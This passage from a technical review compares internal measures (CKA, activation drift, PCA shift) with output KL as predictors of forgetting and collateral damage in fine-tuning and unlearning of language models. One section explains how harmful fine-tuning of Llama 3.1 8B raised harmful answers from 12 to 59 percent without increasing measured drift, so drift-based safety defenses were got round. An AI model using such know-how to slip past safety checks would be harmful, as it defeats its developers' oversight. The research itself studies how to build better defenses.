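where $v$ ranges over directions of length 1 in the tangent space. It is the average squared change in the other outputs, per unit of squared movement, along the direction that affects them least. If $\gamma$ is above zero, every direction available for learning the examples also changes the other outputs.

Let $\theta_0$ and $\hat\theta$ be the weights before and after fine-tuning. With outputs on their original scale, the theorem states that

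$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\|f_{\hat\theta}(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2 \ \ge\ c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

Here $r$ lists the base model's errors on the fine-tuning examples, $\sigma$ is the most that a unit change in the weights can alter the outputs for those examples, and $c$ is an unspecified positive constant. To correct the errors, the weights must move by at least about $\|r\|/\sigma$. Nearly all of that movement lies in the tangent space, where each unit of movement produces a root-mean-square change of at least $\gamma$ in the other outputs.

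In a linear model, $f_\theta(x)=\theta\cdot x$, suppose the only fine-tuning example is $(1,0)$ and its output must rise by 2. Gradient descent adds $(2,0)$ to the weights. This raises the output for $(10,0)$ by 20 but does not change the output for $(0,100)$. Both inputs are far from the example, but only the first points in the same direction.

The theorem assumes squared-error loss, gradient descent that fits the examples perfectly, and far fewer examples than weights. It also assumes that the weights move so little that the matrices $J_x$ barely change, which theorists call lazy training. Fine-tuning a language model usually involves a different loss and often many more examples. The bound tends to weaken as examples are added, because $\gamma$ depends on the least harmful direction in a growing space. A small $\gamma$ therefore doesn't show that spillover will be small.

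Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small models with artificial data. They trained each model on two populations of inputs, A and B, then fine-tuned it on altered labels for a few inputs from A and measured the spillover, meaning the change on B. In one experiment, each population lay near its own six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 altered examples, average spillover in a linear model rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared. In a model with one attention layer, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. The average squared distance between inputs from A and B cannot explain the increase, because both populations are centered on zero and the distance is therefore the same in every condition.

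In another experiment, B had the same mean as A but a larger variance, so its inputs were further from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover increased with distance, although one might expect nearby inputs to be affected most. This result is harder to interpret because larger inputs also produce larger output changes in a linear model. Both experiments measured distance between inputs, so distance between activations could still predict spillover.

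Penalizing movement away from the original weights substantially reduced that movement, but spillover remained large when the overlap was high. The experiments support overlap as an explanation for spillover in small models, but whether it predicts side effects in large language models remains untested.

### Which disagreements to expect

Internal and behavioral measures should agree best when updates differ only in strength. The formula with $G$ implies that doubling a small shift in a fixed direction quadruples output KL, so both measures rank the updates in the same order. But different training methods can move activations in different directions, so two updates that move them equally far can affect outputs by different amounts. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the same amount of drift came with different amounts of forgetting.

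Large shifts in representation that have little effect on outputs should be common, because few directions matter for each prediction. They should be less common after training than after random perturbation, because training updates are based on their effect on outputs. A small measured shift with a large loss of accuracy is most likely when the update acts after the measured layer, or when the model's top answers score only slightly higher than the alternatives.

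Even a perfect estimate of $G$ would predict only output KL, which does not separate helpful changes from harmful ones.

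## Experiments that control the amount of internal change

Ordinary fine-tuning that moves activations further has often also run for longer or used more unusual data, so it is hard to tell how the distance itself relates to the damage. Some researchers therefore compare different kinds of update that move activations by about the same amount, or train a model toward a chosen distance or CKA score and then test what it can do.

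### Similar distances with different damage

Tonmoy updated E5-base-v2, which turns text into vectors for search, in several ways. One was contrastive fine-tuning, which moves the vector for a question toward the vector for a passage that answers it and away from the vectors for other passages, much like E5's original training. Another was masked-word training, which hides some words in a text and trains the model to fill them in. Tonmoy also added random noise to the weights of one copy.

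Tonmoy compared each version with the original model on 1,000 search queries, using nearest-neighbor overlap and CKA, and then tested for harm on two retrieval benchmarks, MS MARCO (web searches) and NFCorpus (medical questions). Scores on both are out of 100 and are higher when relevant passages rank nearer the top of the first ten results. The table shows the change in each score in points, averaged over three runs for trained updates.

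| Update | Neighbor overlap | CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random low-rank update | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| Contrastive, LoRA | 0.60 | 0.88 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise | 0.57 | 0.88 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive, full fine-tuning | 0.57 | 0.85 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia text | 0.48 | 0.82 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, MS MARCO text | 0.43 | 0.81 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

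Masked-word training on MS MARCO text lowered the score on that benchmark by 10.2 points, while contrastive LoRA training lowered it by 2.1, although their CKA scores were fairly close. They were not closer because the most damaged models also moved the most. CKA ranks the six updates almost correctly by damage on both benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but it predicts the size of the loss much less well. From one contrastive update to the other, CKA fell by 0.03 and the MS MARCO loss grew by 0.7 points. From there to masked-word training on Wikipedia, CKA fell by another 0.03, but the loss grew by 6.9 points.

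A steep rise in damage below some CKA threshold could produce the same pattern whatever the type of training, but it cannot explain the NFCorpus results for random noise. The noise and contrastive LoRA both had a CKA of 0.88, yet the noise lowered the score by 6.6 points and contrastive LoRA by 1.4. Full contrastive fine-tuning had a lower CKA than the noise but lowered the score by only 1.6 points. On MS MARCO, the noise did less damage than either contrastive update, so no single ranking of these three updates can match the damage on both benchmarks.

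The choice of comparison inputs explains part of the mismatch. Tonmoy also computed CKA on passages from NFCorpus, where contrastive LoRA scored 0.91, full contrastive fine-tuning 0.89 and the noise 0.86. On those inputs, all six updates rank in the same order by CKA as by their NFCorpus losses. Six updates are too few to establish a rule, but the result supports measuring activations on inputs like those in the relevant test.

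The damage could have come from the text rather than the training method, since Wikipedia text differs from search text. Tonmoy repeated masked-word training on the same MS MARCO passages that the contrastive version had used, having stated in advance that a loss of at least 5 points would point to the method. The loss was 10.2 points, about the same as with Wikipedia. This is not very surprising, since both benchmarks test how well a model matches questions to passages, and only the contrastive method trains it to do that. The distance between activations does not measure this difference in what the two methods train for.

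On BERT, an older language model, the update that moved activations further also raised the NFCorpus score more. BERT learned by filling in masked words, so more training of that kind changed it little. Neighbor overlap was 0.84 and the score rose by 1.2 points. Contrastive training reduced overlap to 0.32 and raised the score by 16 points, from 7 to 23.

Tonmoy had planned to compare the two kinds of training at similar overlaps, between 0.28 and 0.36, but the masked-word version changed too little, which made the test invalid under its own rules. The result still shows that a large internal change can accompany a large improvement. Better retrieval was the purpose of the contrastive training and neither version got worse, so the result is not evidence about collateral damage.

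Tonmoy concludes that distance alone does not predict the sign or size of a change in performance across different kinds of training, though it does track the size within one kind. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), deliberately disabling either of two parts of the feed-forward step gave nearly the same CKA at the layer examined, but the two kinds of damage led to different behavior.

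### Harmful answers under a limit on drift

Some defenses against harmful fine-tuning try to keep activations close to their original values, on the theory that a model becomes unsafe because its activations drift. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested that theory on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on harmful examples while penalizing the L2 distance between its activations and the original ones at every layer. They then gave the model 1,000 new harmful requests and used a classifier to judge its answers.

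Between two points in training, the average drift stayed at about 35 while the share of harmful answers rose from 12 to 59 percent. Training the model without any penalty on a harmless task, judging whether film reviews were positive, produced more drift than this. A drift threshold high enough to allow the harmless update would therefore have allowed the harmful one too.

The experiment penalized drift but did not cap it, so drift could still increase if that allowed a better fit to the harmful examples. However, the measured drift barely changed, so extra drift does not explain the rise in harm. Activations can shift in a different direction while staying equally far from where they started. For example, two shifts of length 35 from the same starting point, at right angles to each other, end about 49 units apart. Averaging over layers can also hide an increase in one layer if it is offset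 by a decrease in another.

Distances between weights have the same weakness. In a similar test with a penalty on weight changes, the harmful share rose from 8 to 73 percent while the distance from the original weights fell from 0.90 to 0.88. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) reports a related effect in harmless fine-tuning. Altering only the optimizer's record of past gradients changed how well the model retained an earlier task, even though the size of the first altered update was held fixed.

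Limiting drift worked much better when Lu and colleagues did it on the right inputs and at the right layer. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples while penalizing changes in its activations at the last token of each of eight risky prompts. The model gave harmful answers to 77 percent of harmful requests with the penalty at layer 2, 56 percent with it at layer 30, and 6 percent with it at layer 32, the last layer.

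Much of this difference arises because layers after the penalized one can still learn to turn the same activations into a different answer. After layer 32, the only step left is the conversion to token scores. But holding the last activation in place at the end of a prompt fixes only the first token of the reply to that prompt. In these experiments, the penalty also strongly protected later tokens and other prompts, since penalizing changes on just one risky prompt also reduced harmful answers to about 6 percent.

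Limits on output changes can fail for similar reasons. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions with a penalty on reverse KL, measured on the tokens of the new task's answers. Weak penalties had almost no effect on forgetting, and stronger ones could reduce learning of the new task without restoring earlier abilities. KL on one task's answers is a poor substitute for KL on the tasks a developer wants to protect.

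### A high CKA without the capability

Training a model to have a high CKA with a working model does not necessarily make it work. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, took a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and reset all 24 of its layers to random values, keeping only the part that converts tokens to vectors and back. Han then trained the copy to match the original's CKA, its logits or both:

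| Training target | CKA with the original | Perplexity, relative to the original | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 times | about 0% |
| Logits only | 0.894 | 1.02 times | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 times | 92% |

The model trained on CKA reached an almost perfect CKA but did much worse than guessing evenly among all 151,936 tokens. Such guessing would give a perplexity only about 6,600 times the original model's, assuming the original's was about 23, as in a related test. The model trained on logits recovered almost fully with a much lower CKA. In experiments where Han reset only some layers, the broken models already had a CKA of about 0.90 before any retraining. A broken model and a repaired one can therefore have roughly the same CKA.

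However, the comparison between the two training targets was uneven. Han matched CKA only at the last token of each text but matched logits at every token, and then measured perplexity over all tokens. When Han matched logits at the last token alone, perplexity remained more than 700 times the original model's, close to the 742 times that resulted from CKA training on a model with 40 percent of its middle layers reset. Much of the apparent advantage of logits may therefore come from covering more tokens. The experiment still shows that near-perfect CKA at the measured positions does not guarantee that the model works on the whole text.

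Han's explanation for the failure is that CKA ignores rotation, so training on CKA alone does not steer a model toward the one rotation that its output layer can use. For the same reason, *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) had already rejected CKA as a training target for joining parts of different networks. It also found that joins could work well with a much lower CKA.

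However, Han's results do not establish that rotation broke the trained model, because the model may also have lost information in low-variance directions, which barely affect CKA. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted random data until it resembled recordings of brain activity. At the same similarity score, data adjusted for CKA captured fewer of the low-variance components than data adjusted for a measure based on Procrustes distance. Training a new output layer on the broken model would help distinguish the two explanations, because a new layer could undo a rotation but could not restore lost information.

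Rebuilding a model from random layers is also very different from an ordinary update. In another experiment, Han trained a working copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B to match a larger model's activations, using a learned linear map because the two models had layers of different widths. Perplexity rose from 21 to more than a million in all three runs. Training on the larger model's logits rather than its activations lowered perplexity slightly, to 20.8, and training on both gave 20.9. This experiment is closer to ordinary fine-tuning because the model worked at the start, but the training that broke it had no target for the outputs, whereas ordinary fine-tuning always has one.

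### A low CKA without new behavior

The reverse case is a model whose activations look very different while its behavior stays much the same. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of models one after another and penalized each new model for high CKA with an earlier one. The aim was to make the models learn different things, so that their combined predictions would be better on unfamiliar data.

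In image classifiers, lowering CKA changed what the models learned. Probes trained on the combined activations of a group trained with the CKA penalty reached 35.7 percent accuracy on a new set of images, compared with 29.8 percent for a group trained without it.

For language models, the penalty lowered CKA but didn't improve the loss on a different kind of text. Yunis trained small models on simple stories and tested them on Wikipedia articles in simple English. The average loss was 7.69 with the penalty and 7.68 without it, and four variations of the penalty did no better. Yunis also compared the gradients of the next-token loss, which indicate how the loss would respond to small changes in the model. The gradients were very similar across the models, so Yunis concluded that the penalty had lowered CKA without changing the models' predictions much.

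That conclusion is plausible but the evidence is indirect, because models with similar gradients don't necessarily give similar answers, and models with the same average loss can make different mistakes. These models were also trained separately, rather than being a base model and its update. Davari and colleagues provide more direct evidence that CKA can change greatly with little effect on behavior. They trained an image classifier so that its CKA scores formed pictures, while keeping its accuracy.

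A network can lower its CKA simply by repeating itself. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can be enough to push CKA toward zero. Suppose a layer represents 100 unrelated features of equal variance, with one neuron for each. A second network computes the same features but copies one of them into $m$ neurons, and its next layer averages the copies. Both networks give identical outputs, but their CKA is

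$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{m+99}{10\sqrt{m^2+99}}.$$

With 100 copies, this is 0.20. Amplifying the feature tenfold in a single neuron would affect CKA the same way, because it also multiplies that feature's contribution to the dot products by 100. An update could do this without adding neurons, as long as the next layer scaled the feature back down. Yunis did not establish whether anything like this happened in the language models.

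Other ways of comparing activations have similar problems. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzed deep linear networks, which are simple enough to study exactly, and tested how well a linear map could predict one network's activations from another's. The accuracy of the prediction depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had found, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

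### Varying the amount of change

Counterexamples show that a small L2 drift or a high CKA does not by itself guarantee that a model's behavior is preserved. But researchers built most of these cases on purpose, by training on harmful examples or by rewarding a model for its CKA score, so they cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary updates change behavior without a large change in these measures. Experiments that vary the amount of internal change provide some evidence that distance and damage usually rise together.

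Han made 135 transplants between copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each put a block of layers that Han had altered, slightly or severely, into an intact copy. Han compared activations at the point where the block joined the rest of the model, and counted a transplant as a success if perplexity less than doubled. Of the transplants, 64 percent succeeded. Higher CKA went with less damage, with a correlation of 0.59 between CKA and a score based on perplexity. The correlation for Procrustes distance was stronger, at $-0.76$ (negative because a larger distance meant more damage).

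Han varied the strength of the alterations, so almost any measure of change would correlate somewhat with damage. The failures of transplants close to the output are more informative, because they occurred even with a CKA of about 1.00. Small mismatches there caused large changes in the output. A single CKA threshold would therefore be too lenient near the output or too strict elsewhere.

Pruning also changes a model by degrees, as more of its weights are removed. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) compared CKA with a measure based on the loss of models partway between the original and pruned weights. As pruning increased, the loss-based measure worsened earlier and more sharply than CKA fell. The two measures have different units, so their slopes are only roughly comparable, but a high CKA is weak evidence that a pruned model has changed little.

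If internal change contributes to forgetting, limiting that change should reduce forgetting. *PRISM* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with a penalty on changes in the shape of its activations. The penalty reduced forgetting, measured as the average absolute change on five other benchmarks, from 0.815 to 0.680. A penalty on changes in the weights reduced it only to 0.763. The model with the shape penalty also had a lower loss on the new task than the model without a penalty, so the reduction in forgetting did not come from learning less. This supports using internal measures to reduce damage during training, but the measure of forgetting counted improvements as well as losses, and 83 percent of the measured forgetting remained.

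## Comparisons across many fine-tuned models: which measure predicts forgetting

Developers comparing ordinary fine-tuned models can't hold constant how far the activations move, so they need to know how well each measure ranks the models by how much they have forgotten. Shenfeld and colleagues came closest to comparing the measures directly, and output KL clearly predicted forgetting best. But they used a small image classifier, and the evidence from language models is more mixed.

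### Output KL against activation shift

The comparison needed hundreds of training runs, which would have taken too much compute with language models. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on telling even digits from odd ones. The network answered with one of ten digits, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so it could solve the task in many ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing images.

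They fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and with several kinds of supervised labels, at 15 learning rates, which gave about 500 versions of the network per method (including versions saved partway through training). For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting and reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
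|---|---|
| Forward output KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse output KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation shift, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation shift, L1 | 0.52 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Output KL predicted forgetting much better than the other measures, even though it was measured only on the digits and not on the clothing. Activation shift did worse because its relation to forgetting depended on the training method. Its $R^2$ of 0.55 is still useful, since for a straight-line fit it would correspond to a correlation of 0.74. The L2 distance between output distributions did no better than activation shift, so measuring outputs was not enough by itself to predict forgetting well.

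The comparison did not include CKA, Mahalanobis distance or probes. The task may also favor output KL unusually strongly, because the network uses the same ten outputs for digits and clothing.

Shenfeld and colleagues also went beyond correlation by running supervised training on the correct labels that were closest, in KL, to the base network's own predictions. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, whereas training on other supervised labels had caused more, so the kind of training cannot fully explain forgetting. The result is weaker evidence that KL matters more than activation shift, because training on these labels probably moved the network's activations less too.

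The paper reports an $R^2$ of 0.71 for output KL on language models, but no $R^2$ for activation shift or weight change. The ranking in the table is therefore untested on language models, which matter most here.

The paper does report one internal measure for language models, CKNNA similarity to the base model on random Wikipedia paragraphs. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, which had caused much more forgetting. The measure therefore tracked the difference in forgetting between the two methods, even on unrelated text. However, the comparison covers only two groups, so any measure that differs between reinforcement learning and supervised training would also have tracked it.

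### When the training method explains the correlation

A correlation across runs shows that a measure ranks those particular runs well, but not why. If half the runs use a training method that causes little forgetting and half use one that causes a lot, any measure that is higher for the second method will correlate with forgetting, even if it cannot rank two runs of the same method. The training method alone would then predict forgetting almost as well as the measure.

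Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) provide enough data in *Retaining by Doing* to check this for output KL. They trained two language models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge, and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They used three methods for each task. One was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards an answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question. The other two were supervised training on correct answers, written in one case by a larger model and in the other by the model itself before training.

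Across these 18 runs, forward KL on the new task had a correlation of 0.52 with the average loss on other tasks. This gives an $R^2$ of about 0.27, much lower than the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although a quadratic curve can fit somewhat better than a straight line.

The correlation is weak partly because it pools the tasks. On Countdown, supervised training gave a KL of roughly 800 to 1,250 and losses of 20 to 30 points. On general knowledge, the KL was only 3 to 48, but the losses were similar, at 12 to 35 points. Correlations from the published figures are higher within each task, at 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two. A KL value is therefore hard to interpret without other runs on the same task.

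Most of the agreement within tasks comes from the gap between training methods. GRPO had a lower KL and a smaller loss than both supervised methods in all six combinations of model and task. Between the two supervised methods, the one with the higher KL had the larger loss in only two of the six. Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples, so noise may account for some of the other four cases.

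The GRPO runs also included a KL penalty, which partly explains their low KL. Removing the penalty left forgetting about the same in most cases. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on answers the model generates as it learns. Supervised training also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

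*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which add random noise to a model's weights and move toward the versions that score best. With evolution strategies, KL rose during training as accuracy on an older task fell, but with GRPO, KL had no clear relation to that accuracy. The GRPO result is only weak evidence against KL as a predictor of forgetting, because accuracy stayed stable and there was little forgetting to predict. It does show that the same KL value can accompany forgetting under one method and be harmless under another.

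Internal measures have the same problem. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three versions of Qwen3-14B on the same math questions: one on a larger model's answers with long reasoning, one on a larger model's answers without it, and one with reinforcement learning. They measured PCA shift, which is closely related to mean PCA distance, and tested the models on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. The base model's average score on these tasks was 45.7.

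| Training | PCA shift on these tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, long reasoning | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, no long reasoning | 113.7 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning produced the smallest shift and was the only method that improved the score. But the supervised model trained on long reasoning shifted by almost the same amount and scored 32 points lower. It also scored lower than the other supervised model, which had shifted three times as far. PCA shift can miss much of the movement, so other internal measures might have predicted forgetting better.

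Output KL separated the methods more sharply than PCA shift did. On an instruction-following test, output KL was 0.283 for the supervised model without long reasoning and 0.019 for the reinforcement learning model, a ratio of about 15. The PCA shifts of the same two models differed by a factor of 3. Neither ratio measures how much more one model forgot, and three models are too few to establish a correlation.

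Some of the lost points may also reflect a change in style. When asked to write a resignation email, a supervised model inserted words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a math problem. Huan and colleagues found 158 places where the token the supervised model chose had shifted in the base model's ranking, compared with 14 for the reinforcement learning model.

### When the learning rate explains it

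The learning rate controls the size of each weight update during training. A higher rate usually increases both internal change and forgetting, so the two can correlate strongly across runs even if, among runs with the same rate, those with more internal change don't show more forgetting. In that case, the learning rate would predict forgetting just as well, and a developer knows the rate before training starts.

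The strongest result in favor of internal measures has this problem. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognize either types of land in satellite photos or breeds of pets. The 48 runs covered full fine-tuning and LoRA, four learning rates and three random seeds. Forgetting was the share of its original accuracy that CLIP lost on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images not used in fine-tuning.

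Xia computed CKA with the original model on about 200 unlabeled images from the fine-tuning dataset. The rank correlation between CKA and retained accuracy was 0.96. The correlation was $-0.92$ for the distance between the models' output vectors and $-0.84$ for weight change (negative because more change went with less retained accuracy). Xia fixed the analysis before testing it on 48 more runs, with textures and traffic signs as the new tasks. The correlations in those runs were 0.95, $-0.94$ and $-0.88$, in the same order.

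However, the learning rate caused much of the variation. When Xia raised it from the lowest to the highest value in full fine-tuning on satellite photos, the retained share fell from 55 percent to 4 percent. Within a single combination of dataset and training method, where the learning rate still varied, the average correlation for CKA was 0.79. Because the 48 runs included only 16 distinct combinations of settings, Xia could not establish that CKA predicted forgetting better than output distance or weight change.

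CKA measured after the first of six passes through the data predicted the final loss as well as CKA measured at the end did. That could save a developer time, but the runs' ranking by CKA hardly changed after the first pass, partly because the learning rate was near its peak during that pass.

A more practical test is whether a measure helps choose among models that have learned the new task about equally well. Xia took the satellite runs whose accuracy was within two points of the best. On average, these runs kept 41 percent of the original CIFAR-100 accuracy. The run with the highest CKA kept 50 percent, and the run with the smallest output distance kept 57 percent. Both measures helped, but by less than one might expect from correlations above 0.9.

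Weight change predicted forgetting less reliably. In one comparison on the satellite photos, training only the last block of layers changed the weights more than training the whole network at a lower learning rate, yet the model with only its last block trained kept 84 percent of its original accuracy and the other kept 22 percent. On the texture dataset, selecting a run by weight change gave one that kept 23 percent, although another run with similar accuracy on the new task kept 86 percent.

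Matching performance on the new task matters because a low learning rate can reduce forgetting by reducing learning. When Chen and colleagues used supervised training on a model's own answers, the lower of two learning rates caused less forgetting, but the model never matched the higher rate's performance on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

The two results do not contradict each other, because Xia did not test output KL and Shenfeld and colleagues did not fit a curve for CKA. A fair test would compute both measures on the same runs and compare them within each training method and learning rate.

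### Model size as a third explanation

Model size can also distort a comparison. In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on four collections of text, using LoRA with the same settings. Blackwell measured internal change with a crosscoder, which learns a shared list of features for two models, and compared this change with output KL.

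Across all 12 runs, the correlation between internal change and KL was 0.71, because the largest models had higher values on both measures. Among the four 70B runs, it was $-0.80$. Of these four, the model trained on advertising copy changed most internally but had the lowest KL (0.48), while the one trained on instructions changed least but had the highest (1.41).

The negative correlation is only suggestive. If the two measures' rankings of four models were unrelated, a correlation of $-0.8$ or lower would occur one time in six. The result also depends on which internal measure is used, since in the late layers CKA indicated that the instruction-trained model had changed most. The study compared internal change with output change, not with lost ability. It is a useful warning about pooling models of different sizes, but it does not establish that internal and output change are negatively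 correlated in large models.

### Keeping the recipe fixed

The cleanest way to rule out these explanations is to vary only the random seed. Ding and colleagues studied 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned in this way, from the same starting weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies did about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on a set of trick sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent.

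Ding and colleagues took the copy that did best on the trick sentences and measured how far every other copy's activations were from that copy's, using only ordinary sentences. Averaged over the 12 layers, the rank correlation between greater distance and lower accuracy on the trick sentences was 0.57 for a measure based on canonical correlation analysis, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. Activations on ordinary sentences therefore contained information about a failure that accuracy on ordinary sentences did not reveal.

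The correlations were much weaker in the harder tests. For 100 smaller BERT models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning, they were between 0.20 and 0.24 on questions involving antonyms, and between 0.03 and 0.12 on questions involving numbers. For image classifiers trained with different seeds and tested on corrupted images, they were about 0.05. But when the activations came from different layers of BERT, and so differed greatly, CKA and Procrustes distance had correlations close to 0.9 with a probe's accuracy.

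Internal measures thus did well when the differences were large and poorly when they were subtle. These tests are indirect evidence because none of them measured forgetting relative to a base model, but they suggest that correlations above 0.9 across different learning rates will shrink when the training recipe is held constant.

Ding and colleagues also tested how much damage each measure fails to detect. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, until the measured change exceeded the usual difference between models trained with different random seeds. CKA crossed this threshold only after 97 percent of the components were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Procrustes distance crossed it after about 85 percent of the components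 were deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70 percent. The measure based on canonical correlation analysis crossed it after about 55 percent, when accuracy was 75 percent. This measure was the most sensitive here, but in another test it responded too strongly to harmless differences between seeds.

### Where the change happens and which abilities suffer

A single measure of change across the whole model may predict forgetting poorly because it includes changes to unimportant parts. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the layers that change most are also the ones a task depends on. Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

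To find the important parts, they used edge attribution patching. This method compares an input with a corrupted version, such as a film review with the word "tedious" masked. For each connection inside the model, it estimates how much the score of the correct answer would change if the connection carried its value from the corrupted input:

$$S = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla_a \mathcal{L}\cdot\Delta a]\,\big|.$$

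Here $\Delta a$ is the difference in activation between the two inputs, and the gradient $\nabla_a\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the correct answer's lead responds to changes in the activation.

Replacing the values of the 400 highest-scoring connections with those from corrupted inputs reduced performance by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent for 400 random connections. The highest-scoring connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers where attention patterns had changed most. CKA changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, regardless of where these connections were. The amount of change in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much the new task relies on that layer.

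This does not settle whether changes to important parts predict forgetting. Li and colleagues studied that question by comparing the connections important to different tasks. When two tasks shared more of these connections, fine-tuning on one tended to damage the other more. But overlap leaves most of the variation unexplained. In the published figures for Llama-3.2-1B, training on sentiment reduced performance on the other tasks by an average of 81 percent, while training on question answering or translation reduced it by 11 percent, even though the average overlap was almost the same, at 29 and 28 percent. Sentiment training may do more damage because it teaches the model to answer with a single label, so the model stops producing the longer answers that the other tasks require.

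Li and colleagues also froze the shared components during fine-tuning. In all nine cases, performance on the second task was 2 to 84 percent higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than the correlation, but freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can change. They did not compare the result with freezing the same number of randomly chosen components, so the benefit may not depend on choosing the shared ones.

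Fine-tuning also harms some abilities more than others. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuning on new documents did the most harm to instruction following, math and programming, which had improved greatly during post-training, the training stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It did little harm to abilities that post-training had barely improved. Across tasks, the gain from post-training had a correlation of about 0.9 with the loss from fine-tuning. A developer can calculate this gain before fine-tuning and without access to activations. It predicts which abilities will suffer, but it cannot rank different fine-tuned versions of the same model by how much they forget.

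## Unlearning studies: what remains inside and what can be recovered

Unlearning can fail because the target knowledge survives or because the update damages knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. Only the damage is collateral change, but researchers use the same activation distances as evidence about both. A large shift suggests successful removal when measured on the forget set, but damage when measured on the retain set. To check whether the target knowledge is gone, researchers usually fine-tune the model briefly and test how easily the knowledge returns, which is called relearning.

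### A hundred requests in a row

Xu and colleagues measured models' accuracy and activations at each stage of unlearning and relearning. Their main models were Yi-6B, which unlearned computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, and Qwen2.5-7B, which unlearned math problems. They compared six methods. Three use gradient ascent, one alone, one with ordinary training on the retain set, and one with a penalty on output KL on the retain set. Two use negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler way of making the forget set's text less likely, with or without the same KL penalty. The sixth trains on random labels.

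A single unlearning request had shallow effects. At the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent with the KL penalty lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 71.0 percent, and one pass of relearning brought it back to about 77. Under plain gradient ascent, CKA with the original model stayed near 1 at every layer.

Real deletion requests arrive over time, so Xu and colleagues also ran up to 100 requests in sequence, each starting from the model left by the previous one. They then retrained the model on as much data as the forget set contained, to test relearning. These are the results for plain gradient ascent on Yi-6B after 100 requests, with relearning on the forget set itself. Accuracies are in percent. Before unlearning, they were 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set.

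| Learning rate | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Mean PCA distance, forget set | Mean PCA distance, retain set | Forget accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8 | 14.4 | 9.6 | 6.9 | 80.8 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 8.8 | 80.0 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.05 | 0.0 | 133.2 | 121.5 | 2.1 |

All three models had lost most of their accuracy on both sets, so it was hard to predict from the scores that two would recover fully and the third would not. The mean PCA distance at the highest learning rate was more than ten times the distance at either of the other two rates.

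Xu and colleagues sort such outcomes into four regimes. Forgetting is catastrophic if accuracy falls sharply on both the retain set and the forget set, and reversible if relearning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set.

| | Relearning restores the knowledge | Relearning fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retain accuracy collapses | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, lower learning rates | Gradient ascent, 100 requests, highest learning rate |
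| Retain accuracy mostly survives | Single requests | The goal of unlearning |

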